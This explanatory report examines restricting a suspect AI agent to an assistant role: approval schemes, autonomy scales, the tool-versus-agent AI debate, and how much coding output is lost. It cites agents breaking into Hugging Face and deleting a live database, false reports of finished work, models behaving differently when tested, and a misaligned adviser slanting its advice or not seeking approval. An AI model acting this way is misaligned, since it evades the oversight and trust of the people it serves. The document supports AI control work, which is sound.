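# Withdrawing autonomy from a suspect AI model while keeping it as an assistant

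## What changes when a suspect AI agent is turned back into an assistant?

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of actions without a person deciding each one. An AI assistant's output takes effect only when a person approves it or carries it out. Many models can serve as either, so a developer or user who loses confidence in a model can stop using it as an agent and keep it as an assistant. In software development, where people use agents most, a programmer who had been handing over whole tasks would go back to reading the model's proposals and deciding which to use.

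There is a case for turning an AI agent back into an assistant when its model is suspect, meaning that its behaviour has given serious but inconclusive evidence of misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The evidence might be a false report of finished work, or something as drastic as what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

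### Between carrying on and shutting down

Bad behaviour rarely shows what a model is aiming at. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misread its instructions, followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, or pursued an aim of its own. Further testing helps, but some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press notice for a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Such a model may pass a test only because it recognised that it was being tested.

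Shutting a model down on evidence like this can disrupt a lot of work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. An earlier Anthropic analysis found that the number of users had doubled between January and mid-February. These users chose the tool, so the 20-hour figure is not a guide to the average programmer, but it indicates what a team of regular users would lose.

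A shutdown loses all of the agent's work whether or not the suspicion is correct. Doing nothing does little harm if the suspicion is wrong but may do a great deal if it is right. Turning the agent into an assistant loses part of the work but lets a person check the rest, and the operator can undo the change if an investigation clears the model. An operator with a good replacement has less need for this compromise, though a replacement from the same developer may share much of the suspect model's training and so fall under the same suspicion.

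### What the restriction removes

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to read a file, search the web or run a command. The loop is part of the scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it information, runs its commands and calls it again.

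In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model produces text that includes a request, such as a command to run. The scaffold extracts the request, runs it and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money. A request to delete a file is only text until the scaffold acts on it, so an operator can restrict an agent without changing the model inside it.

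By changing the scaffold and the accounts behind it, the operator can withdraw four powers:

- running commands, which covers every direct effect on files, networks and other programs
- working unattended, sometimes for hours, with nobody looking at the intermediate steps
- starting further copies of the model and giving each a part of the task
- holding credentials, the passwords and access keys that open databases, email accounts or payment services

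The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it produces, stay the same, and so do any aims it has. A model that would have put a harmful line into a program as an agent can still propose that line as an assistant, but someone has to accept it. Retraining would change the weights, but while the evidence is inconclusive, the developer does not know what to train against.

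The operator has two separate controls. Taking away tools lowers the agent's agency, and requiring consent lowers its autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on tools. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to consult its user has more agency and less autonomy. Neither property depends on how capable the model is, and Feng and colleagues stress that even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

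### Scales of automation

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and their report is the origin of a ten-level scale that is still in use. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made standard, the levels run roughly as follows:

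1. The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
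9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

For a suspect model, the important difference is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the model acts only with a person's consent, whereas at level 6 it acts unless a person objects, even if that person is away and can't respond.

A single scale, though, can't show that a designer may automate different functions to different degrees, so Parasuraman and colleagues separated four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A restricted coding model may still search an entire program and diagnose the fault, which is heavy automation of gathering and analysis, while a person keeps the choice and the action. But that person's choice relies on facts the model collected and an interpretation it supplied. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed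 that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A programmer with an assistant spends less time writing code and more time judging it.

Feng and colleagues based their scale for AI agents on the user's role. They illustrate it with one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, and keep the model and its tools the same. An *operator* plans the research and does the searching, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. A *collaborator* edits the agent's draft plan and splits the work with it, perhaps doing the data analysis while the agent does the reading, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* gives opinions and directions when the agent asks for them, but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed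 alone, for example because it needs an access key or a signature on a consequential step. An *observer* has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

These roles have begun to spread into risk management. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that companies build for their own use, adopts them and traces them to the 1978 scale. The approver role gives the agent the second most autonomy of the five. The agent does nearly everything without asking, and often decides for itself which actions are consequential enough to raise. Feng and colleagues concede that agents may find this hard to determine reliably. The problem is worse with a suspect model, because a misaligned model could choose not to ask. Requiring consent to every action is closer to the operator role, where the agent may propose actions but does not execute them until the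 user approves.

The user in this framework can also be another AI system, so a low level of autonomy does not guarantee that a person is involved. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines its own five autonomy levels and has the same gap. At A0 the system only observes. At A1 it may analyse and propose but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At A2 it may act after human approval "or equivalent external confirmation". At A3 it may act independently within set bounds, and at A4 it may also delegate to subordinate agents. The A2 wording could allow a machine to give the confirmation, so an operator who wants a person's judgement on a suspect model has to specify that it come from a person.

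### Three forms of assistant

The usual name for that requirement is a human in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines the term broadly, to include people who give feedback or label data. It traces the term to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where human responses become training material. Restricting a suspect model calls for a narrower meaning, close to the one from weapons. Here the term means any arrangement in which a person must decide before the system's output takes effect. Three forms of assistant meet this definition, and they differ considerably in what the model can still do.

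In suggestion-only mode, the model has no tools. It produces text or code, and a person does everything else. The model loses all four powers and is in the same position as an ordinary chatbot. This mode corresponds to level 4 on the 1978 scale and to A1 on the A0–A4 scale.

Under per-action approval, as at level 5 or A2, the model proposes each action and the software runs it only after a person agrees. The tools stay connected, and the scaffold may still hold credentials, but the model can use neither without consent. Because the loop pauses at every request, the model cannot work unattended. If a further copy of the model is not subject to the same approval, a single "yes" to starting it creates an agent that nobody supervises. Operators seldom have to build per-action approval from scratch. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026)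 examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found approval of individual operations in 15 of them.

Approval of finished work lets the model work unattended in a closed workspace, and a person reviews the result before it takes effect. The model can run commands and even start copies of itself there, but it has no credentials for live systems and no route to them. This form has no obvious place on any of the scales, because the model is highly autonomous inside the workspace but cannot act outside it. An operator needs both the boundary and the review for protection. Wang and colleagues contrast OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs in a container cut off from the network, with Replit Agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025 after a loose configuration gave it write access to real resources during a development task.

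*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers define and grade agents, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. An operator therefore often already requires approval for some of an agent's actions, and restricting the agent means requiring approval for the rest.

### One repair under four arrangements

An online shop's payment program charges some customers twice, and nobody yet knows why. The cause is that the program resends a charge whenever its connection to the card processor drops, and the processor treats the repeat as a new purchase. The fix is to give each purchase its own reference number, stored in the shop's payment database, so that the processor can recognise and ignore repeats. Suppose an agent needs 40 actions to find and fix the problem: 20 to read files and logs, eight to edit files, ten to run tests, one to change the database and one to install the new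 version on the live servers.

| Step | Full autonomy | Suggestion-only mode | Per-action approval | Approval of finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause (20 actions) | Model chooses what to read | Person chooses what to show the model | Person agrees to each reading | Model reads a copy |
| Write the repair (8) | Model edits the program | Model drafts; person decides what to copy in | Person agrees to each edit | Model edits the copy |
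| Test it (10) | Model runs the tests | Person runs the tests | Person agrees to each run | Model runs tests in the workspace |
| Change the database and install (2) | Model does both | Person does both | Person agrees to each | Person does both after the review |

With full autonomy, the person's only decision is to assign the task. By the time they see a message reporting that the fault is gone, the new code is already handling customers' money.

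In suggestion-only mode, the person decides on and carries out every action, so there is no fixed number of approvals. They open the logs, paste the relevant parts into the conversation, copy in the eight edits and report any test failures back to the model. Because the model has only what they paste, not the whole system, it may well diagnose the wrong fault if they leave out the log that records the dropped connections.

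With per-action approval, a person has to make 40 decisions, each on a single command or edit. That number is realistic, since Wang and colleagues report that one request to Claude Code to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. A prompt halfway through the job might show three new lines in the file that controls resending. Whether those lines are right depends on what the model has already read and on edits it has not yet proposed. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task while keeping track of the plan, the earlier actions and the current state of the work.

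The person can reduce the number of decisions by exempting some actions from approval. If reading is exempt, 20 decisions remain, and if running tests is exempt too, ten remain. Exempting tests is risky because running a test executes whatever code the test file contains, so safety depends on how well the person reviews edits to that file.

With approval of finished work, the model completes 38 of the 40 actions alone in a workspace with a copy of the program, invented customer records and a stand-in for the card processor. The reviewer then sees the changed lines, the test results and the model's explanation. They make one decision on the whole change, including the instructions for altering the database, and carry out the last two actions themselves. If they reject the change, the model tries again and they make a second decision. To know that the repair is sound, the reviewer must either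 work out the cause of the double charges independently or rely on the model's explanation. Relying on the explanation exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself.

This last arrangement suits programming because a programmer can copy a program, then change and test the copy without touching the original. Much other work can't be done on a copy. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email can't finish the job in a closed workspace, because a supplier can't reply until a message is sent. To decide before anything takes effect, a person would have to approve each message or send it themselves.

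## Is an AI that only advises safer in principle?

Every form of assistant puts a person between the model's output and its effects. Long before companies sold coding agents, writers on AI risk were debating whether this would make a very capable AI safe. They called an AI that only gives advice a tool, and one that acts for itself an agent. Most of them had in mind systems far more intelligent than people, but an operator with a suspect model faces the same two questions they debated, which are whether an adviser has aims of its own and how far people can check its advice.

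### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't trying to maximise anything by getting the driver to agree, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

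Karnofsky defined tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports the action, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can choose which kind of program to run. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and explain why.

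Karnofsky thought that such a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, partly because people could examine its reasoning without fear of deliberate deception. He distinguished it from the "oracle" that the institute's writers discussed, an AI with its own goals that people keep "trapped in a box" and force to answer questions. A tool would not need to be confined this way because it would have no motivations.

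### Can an adviser do without aims?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had already argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals. In a passage quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, he reasons that the AI must decide what to learn and must pick one answer from an enormous number of possible ones, which takes powerful optimisation. Karnofsky found this vague, because ordinary software optimises all the time and still works as a tool.

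Yudkowsky's 2012 reply focused on what the AI reports to the user. A programmer has to turn "just make suggestions" into a rule for choosing what appears on the screen. If the rule is to bring the user's beliefs as close as possible to the truth, the program has to model the user's mind and choose its words for their effect on it. A full explanation may also be too much for anyone to follow. The chess computer Deep Blue's complete reason for moving a pawn was a search through billions of move sequences. A biologist who receives a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as promised. Yudkowsky thought that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, though he didn't conclude that tools were a bad idea. He also admitted he had made little progress in saying precisely what a person's approval of a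 suggestion achieves.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that the danger can arise earlier, while the software is still computing its answer. A powerful enough search for solutions may have to plan its own work, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. The best plan it finds might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. Bostrom warned that the apparent safety of a tool "may be illusory". He suggested that it might be better to build an agent on purpose, because programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine its output. However, the plan causes a catastrophe only if the software carries it out, and a model without tools can do that only through people.

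Language models have given both sides some support. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed. In that respect it resembles Karnofsky's tool. But people pursuing goals wrote much of that text, and a model given a goal in its instructions produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written. Branwen considered Bostrom's worry mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained only on prediction, proved good at imitating agents. After the prediction stage, developers typically make models more goal-directed by training them to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters prefer.

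Karnofsky's separation therefore only partly holds. An operator can still switch off execution in the scaffold, but a language model has no separate calculation that it could display. Its explanation of an answer is another output of the same network, shaped by the same training.

### Would people keep using tools?

Branwen argues that even safe tools would lose out to agents, partly because people are slow. If human checking takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can multiply output by 1/*h* at most. A trading program that spends half its decision time waiting for a person can never run more than twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the humans at first added strength by choosing among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games.

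Branwen's second argument is that agents learn more because they can choose which examples to study and which experiments to run. DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions missing from those games. An agent can also act as a tool by confining itself to answers, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool would. Branwen also disputes the original example, Google Maps. It affects traffic through the drivers who follow it, and Google doubtless tests changes to increase its use, so Branwen suggests that it may be a "secret agent" working for advertising revenue.

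These arguments are more about which kind of AI will outcompete the other than about which is safer. If the first is right, an operator who withdraws a suspect model's autonomy will lose output and be constantly tempted to restore that autonomy. The second is weaker here, because a model already trained as an agent keeps the skills it learned by acting and loses only the chance to experiment on its own during the job.

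Karnofsky had heard the argument that developers would build agents to outcompete their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of shortsighted greed, and that security measures were the way to stop them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the fullest case for giving up some of the benefits of autonomy. They reviewed agent products and earlier research to judge how handing over control affects 14 values, from accuracy to privacy. Their five-level scale runs from models whose output has no influence on what the program does next to models that write and run new code beyond any limits developers set in advance. They oppose building the last kind, because freedom to create and run code could let a system override human control. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security grow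 with autonomy, and they saw no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify those risks. They think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance.

This classification is based on reasoning, not on measured harm, and Branwen's examples suggest that it understates what autonomy can add. It does show what a person in the loop can contribute. In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People exposed the error by comparing different warning systems. They could overrule the computer because they had information from elsewhere, which a programmer lacks when relying on a model's own account of a fault.

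Mitchell and colleagues also identify risks, including false information, inconsistency and misplaced trust, that exist at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model. Greater autonomy makes these risks worse, so reducing autonomy should limit the damage without removing the faults that cause it.

### An AI trained to have no stake in its answers

Bengio and his co-authors have tried to design a system that would deserve the trust Karnofsky placed in tools. In their 2025 paper, they divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), each a matter of degree. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most loss-of-control dangers.

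Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and very few affordances. One part, the world model, generates theories that explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, estimates the probability that an answer to a question is true by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum includes all the theories, with more weight on those that fit the data well and can be stated briefly. Suppose two theories fit equally well, but one puts the chance that a drug is harmful at 90% and the other puts it at zero. The system should report 45%, whereas conventional training might settle on either theory and produce a confident wrong answer.

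Under this formula, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. Real training only approximates that ideal. Forecasts can also influence what they predict, such as the result of an election, so the paper suggests asking what would happen if the system's answer had no effect on the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could keep such a system free of aims. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. The data also separate claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company declares its product safe. The system records that the company said so and treats the product's safety as an open question.

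The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious damage, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. There is also no complete method yet for converting raw text into the labelled statements the system needs. Even a successful Scientist AI could become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asked it what an agent would do next and carried out the answers.

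### Aims and permissions

A suspect model's developers trained it to complete tasks, and an operator has since confined it to giving advice. This restriction changes what the model is allowed to do but not any aims it learned in training. *Superintelligence 15* makes the same distinction when it sorts AI systems by how goal-directed they are and how much say people have in what the systems do. It also notes Bostrom's view that an oracle could be either a tool without aims or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions. If a suspect model is misaligned, it is the second kind, which Karnofsky explicitly excluded from his argument.

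Some of the arguments for tool AIs still apply to a suspect model. Whatever its aims, it can't delete a log or copy itself to another computer until a person approves the action. Waiting for approval also slows work to a human pace. Branwen calls that delay crippling for a high-speed trading firm, but also gives the firm Knight Capital as an example of how hard it is to find a fault before losses mount when few people are involved. The delay helps an operator who distrusts the model, because fewer harmful actions can take effect before someone notices the first.

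A misaligned model has aims and may be able to advance them through the people who act on its advice. The claim that a tool has no reason to mislead doesn't apply to such a model, because it assumes the tool has no motivations. The model could mislead people without lying. Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary could omit the drawback people would care about most, or present a plan in the most attractive light. Once a misaligned model can't act directly, advice is its main remaining way to affect the world, so the restriction could give it more reason to slant its advice.

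The proof for Scientist AI doesn't help here either, because it covers only models trained without reinforcement learning that rewards them for bringing about particular states of the world. The 2025 paper describes reinforcement learning as a standard way of teaching an AI new tasks. Bengio and colleagues' broader claim, that removing any one of the three properties prevents most loss of control, looks more promising. But confining a model to advice reduces its affordances without removing them. The same paper points out that even an AI sealed inside a test computer can act through its operators. If an operator carries out every suggestion, the model regains much of its ability to act, though it acts more slowly.

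If the suspicion is wrong, the assistant would be much closer to Karnofsky's tool, and its advice might contain mistakes but none that served a hidden aim. An operator who can't tell whether the suspicion is right has to check the advice as if it might be slanted.

How hard it is to check an answer depends on the question. Bostrom thought that an oracle with the wrong goals could still be useful, and some answers are far easier to check than to find. If a model proposes two factors of a very large number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. The repair to the shop's payment program is harder to check, because even if a test shows that customers now pay only once, the new code could still do something else.

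## How much output is lost without autonomous agents?

A software team that turns its agents into assistants could lose almost no output or more than half of it, depending on which form of assistant it chooses and what it counts as output. Most researchers have measured what happens when developers adopt AI tools rather than when they give them up, so estimates of the loss have to be based on the gains from adoption.

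### Three generations of coding tools

The most detailed figures come from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects, and combined public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools. They compared three kinds of tool:

- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types.
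- Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches and steers.
- Autonomous agents take on a whole task, work alone on a remote machine and hand back a finished change.

In a matched event study, Demirer and colleagues paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who had not. They used the non-adopter's record from exactly a year earlier because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. They tracked each person's weekly output, as a percentage of that person's earlier average, from 11 weeks before the adoption date to 30 weeks after it. Their preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting.

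Autocomplete raised weekly commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases, the packaged versions developers publish for others, rose by only 30%.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look better than it is. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but adopting Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine, was followed by a 23% rise. Even if timing explained all of that 23%, most of the gain from interactive agents would remain.

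### Running the gains backwards

The headline percentages are cumulative. In the study's breakdown by tool, autocomplete adds 36 percentage points, interactive agents add 109 and autonomous agents add 34, all relative to output before adoption. On the rounded totals, a developer with all three tools makes 2.8 times as many commits as before. Removing the autonomous agents reduces that to 2.4 times, a loss of about 14%. Going back to autocomplete alone halves it to 1.4 times.

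The table repeats the calculation with unrounded figures and extends it to other kinds of output. Output before any AI tool is set to 1. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before it becomes part of the main program.

| Output | All three tools | Without autonomous agents | Autocomplete only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 2.79 | 2.45 (12% lost) | 1.36 (51% lost) |
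| Pull requests | 2.48 | 1.77 (29% lost) | 1.11 (55% lost) |
| Projects worked on | 1.53 | 1.39 (9% lost) | 1.14 (26% lost) |
| Releases | 1.31 | not measured | 1.10 (16% lost) |

Pull requests fall further than commits in the middle column because autonomous agents open pull requests themselves. The gap for releases exists because these agents can't publish a release, so the study counts their direct contribution as zero. Code they wrote may still have gone into releases that people published. The study's sample for interactive agents also includes people who used autonomous ones, so autonomous agents may account for part of the 20-point gain in releases. On these estimates, removing only the autonomous agents would reduce releases by between 0% and 16%.

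Adding the increments assumes they share a baseline. Many people who took up agents in 2025 presumably already had autocomplete. For them, giving up both kinds of agent would reduce commits by about 59%, while giving up only the autonomous kind would still reduce them by about 14%.

A team's total loss would probably be smaller than these averages suggest, because the most active developers write most of the code and gained less from the tools. The study averages individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. In the most active quarter of each sample, the three tools added about 21, 62 and 7 points. Those developers would lose about 4% of their commits without autonomous agents and 36% if they went back to autocomplete.

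### Why releases rise so little

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to human bottlenecks. They describe software production as a series of stages, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with effort such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. AI has multiplied the amount of code produced, but people still do much of the work in the later stages.

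The size of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more code can make up for less human effort. At zero, a project needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for every frame. Above 1, plenty of one can largely replace the other. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

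[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output at one stage rises when output at the stage before it rises by 1%. The best fit to the data is σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, so ρ = −3. With those values, doubling the amount of code raises output by 43% at the next stage, 25% at the one after and 17% at the one after that. An unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

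Demirer and colleagues call this exercise suggestive. They fitted both numbers to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete affects only the writing of code. The fitted model predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than interactive agents produced, presumably because agents also help with the later stages.

Code is plentiful, so an operator that restricts a suspect model could lose some of it without losing many releases. But every form of assistant requires more human checking, which is already scarce. If developers approve an assistant's work in time they would have spent finishing and publishing software, releases could fall by more than the 16% in the table. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommended moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software, and a team that restricts its agents would have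 even more reason to do so.

Some of the lost releases might not be missed. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

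### What each form of assistant would keep

The study's three kinds of tool don't exactly match the three forms of assistant. The closest match is approval of finished work, because the kind of autonomous agent the study covers already works on a separate machine and submits a draft pull request, which a developer can accept, reject or send back. A team that already reviews those drafts properly would lose little if the review became compulsory, but one that has been accepting them unread would have to find time to read them.

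Per-action approval differs from ordinary use of an interactive agent, though the developer is present in both cases. Demirer and colleagues classified people by the tool they adopted, not by how often they had to give consent. For example, they identified Claude Code users by a configuration file in their projects, which doesn't show whether those users approved each command. They also note that the same product can work interactively on one task and alone on the next. An agent that needs permission to read a log or run a test is slower than one whose developer only watches and interrupts when something looks wrong, so the 14% loss is probably too low an estimate for a team that moves from autonomous agents to per-action approval.

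Suggestion-only mode has no close match in the data either. The autocomplete figures come from 2022, when the tool could finish a line or a function, and the study left out chatbots. A current model without tools can draft a whole program and explain a fault in it, so it should preserve more output than the 2022 autocomplete did, despite the extra manual work.

Even with a perfect match, the loss would not equal the earlier gain, because some of that gain came from better models and not from more autonomy. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. An operator who restricts an agent keeps the improved model and may also be able to give some tasks to an agent built on a model that is not under suspicion.

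Withdrawal would also lose more output where agents have let people take on work they could not otherwise do. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) studied 5,346 GitHub developers and found that the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, in the month they first used Claude Code. Some of them probably installed the agent because they had already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so the agent may not have caused the whole increase. But a developer who knows only Python and relied on an agent to write Rust can't easily take over the Rust project or judge an assistant's suggestions for it.

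Teams also have to maintain the code that agents write. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that a measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 35% to 43% after open-source projects adopted agents. A team that then withdrew its agents would have to maintain this harder code with less help.

### Does autonomy add much to assistance?

The same study provides a check on the 14% figure because it separates projects by their earlier use of AI tools. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, agents increased monthly commits by 36%. In 117 projects whose developers already used an editor with built-in AI, the increase was only 3%, and it became a decline by the sixth month. This suggests that a team could go back to its AI editor and lose almost no output.

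However, the second group is small, and the 95% range for its estimate is from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. Losing 14% of commits on withdrawal corresponds to gaining 17% on adoption, which is within that range, so the two studies don't conflict. Some of the editors also contained interactive agents, so the comparison is not simply between agents and assistants.

A study of the code editor Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found a larger effect, the trade publication LeadDev reported in November 2025. The study compared 24 organisations using Cursor's agent with eight similar ones that were not. Those with the agent as their default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in the share that developers soon reversed. If removing the agent undid that gain, these organisations would merge 28% fewer pull requests. With only eight organisations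 for comparison, a few unusual ones could have changed the 39% figure a lot.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison, an experiment with 20 students in April and May 2025. Each student worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, used as an assistant, and for 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent, in random order. The tasks included fixing bugs in real programs and gathering data from the web. Students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with the assistant and 60% with the agent. The tasks they solved took 25.1 minutes of their time with the assistant and 12.5 minutes with the agent.

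Much of the difference was routine work. With the assistant, students had to install the right software, run the code and copy error messages into the chat, all of which the agent did alone. Including the agent's own working time, though, a successful task took 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with the assistant. The agent freed students' attention, but per-action approval would remove much of that benefit, because students would have to stay and answer requests during the 15 minutes when the agent had been working alone.

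These results are early and come from a small group of students who used Copilot every week but had never used a coding agent. Both tools have since improved greatly. The students also benefited from doing more of the work themselves when they used the assistant, since 55% said they understood its output better than the agent's.

### Can developers judge the loss themselves?

An operator who asks developers how much output they would lose without autonomous agents may get badly wrong answers. In early 2025 the evaluation organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it, so taking it away would have increased their output.

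METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first experiment and 4% less for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Others left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

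METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Timing the work had also become difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the missing people and tasks are those with the most to gain from AI, so the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. Its experiments compare AI with no AI, so they can't show how much of any speed-up would remain with only an assistant.

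*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software firm whose technology chief had ordered, in June 2025, a doubling of merged pull requests. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the paper estimates that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Losing that gain would reduce output by about 32%, but this is the estimate for giving up AI entirely, so a team that kept an assistant should lose less.

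The gain at this firm grew slowly, from about 12% when a developer started using AI to nearly a doubling of output after nine months. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. A team that mostly maintains an old system may therefore lose much less than one building something new. Withdrawal would also save money. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

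Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, describe a developer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in three years without one. They found that agents' pull requests tended to make simpler changes than people's and that projects accepted them less often. The doubling at He and colleagues' firm is stronger evidence of a real increase, because the typical pull request there also grew from 35 lines to 61. Reversals did not become more common, though counting them would miss faults that nobody had noticed.

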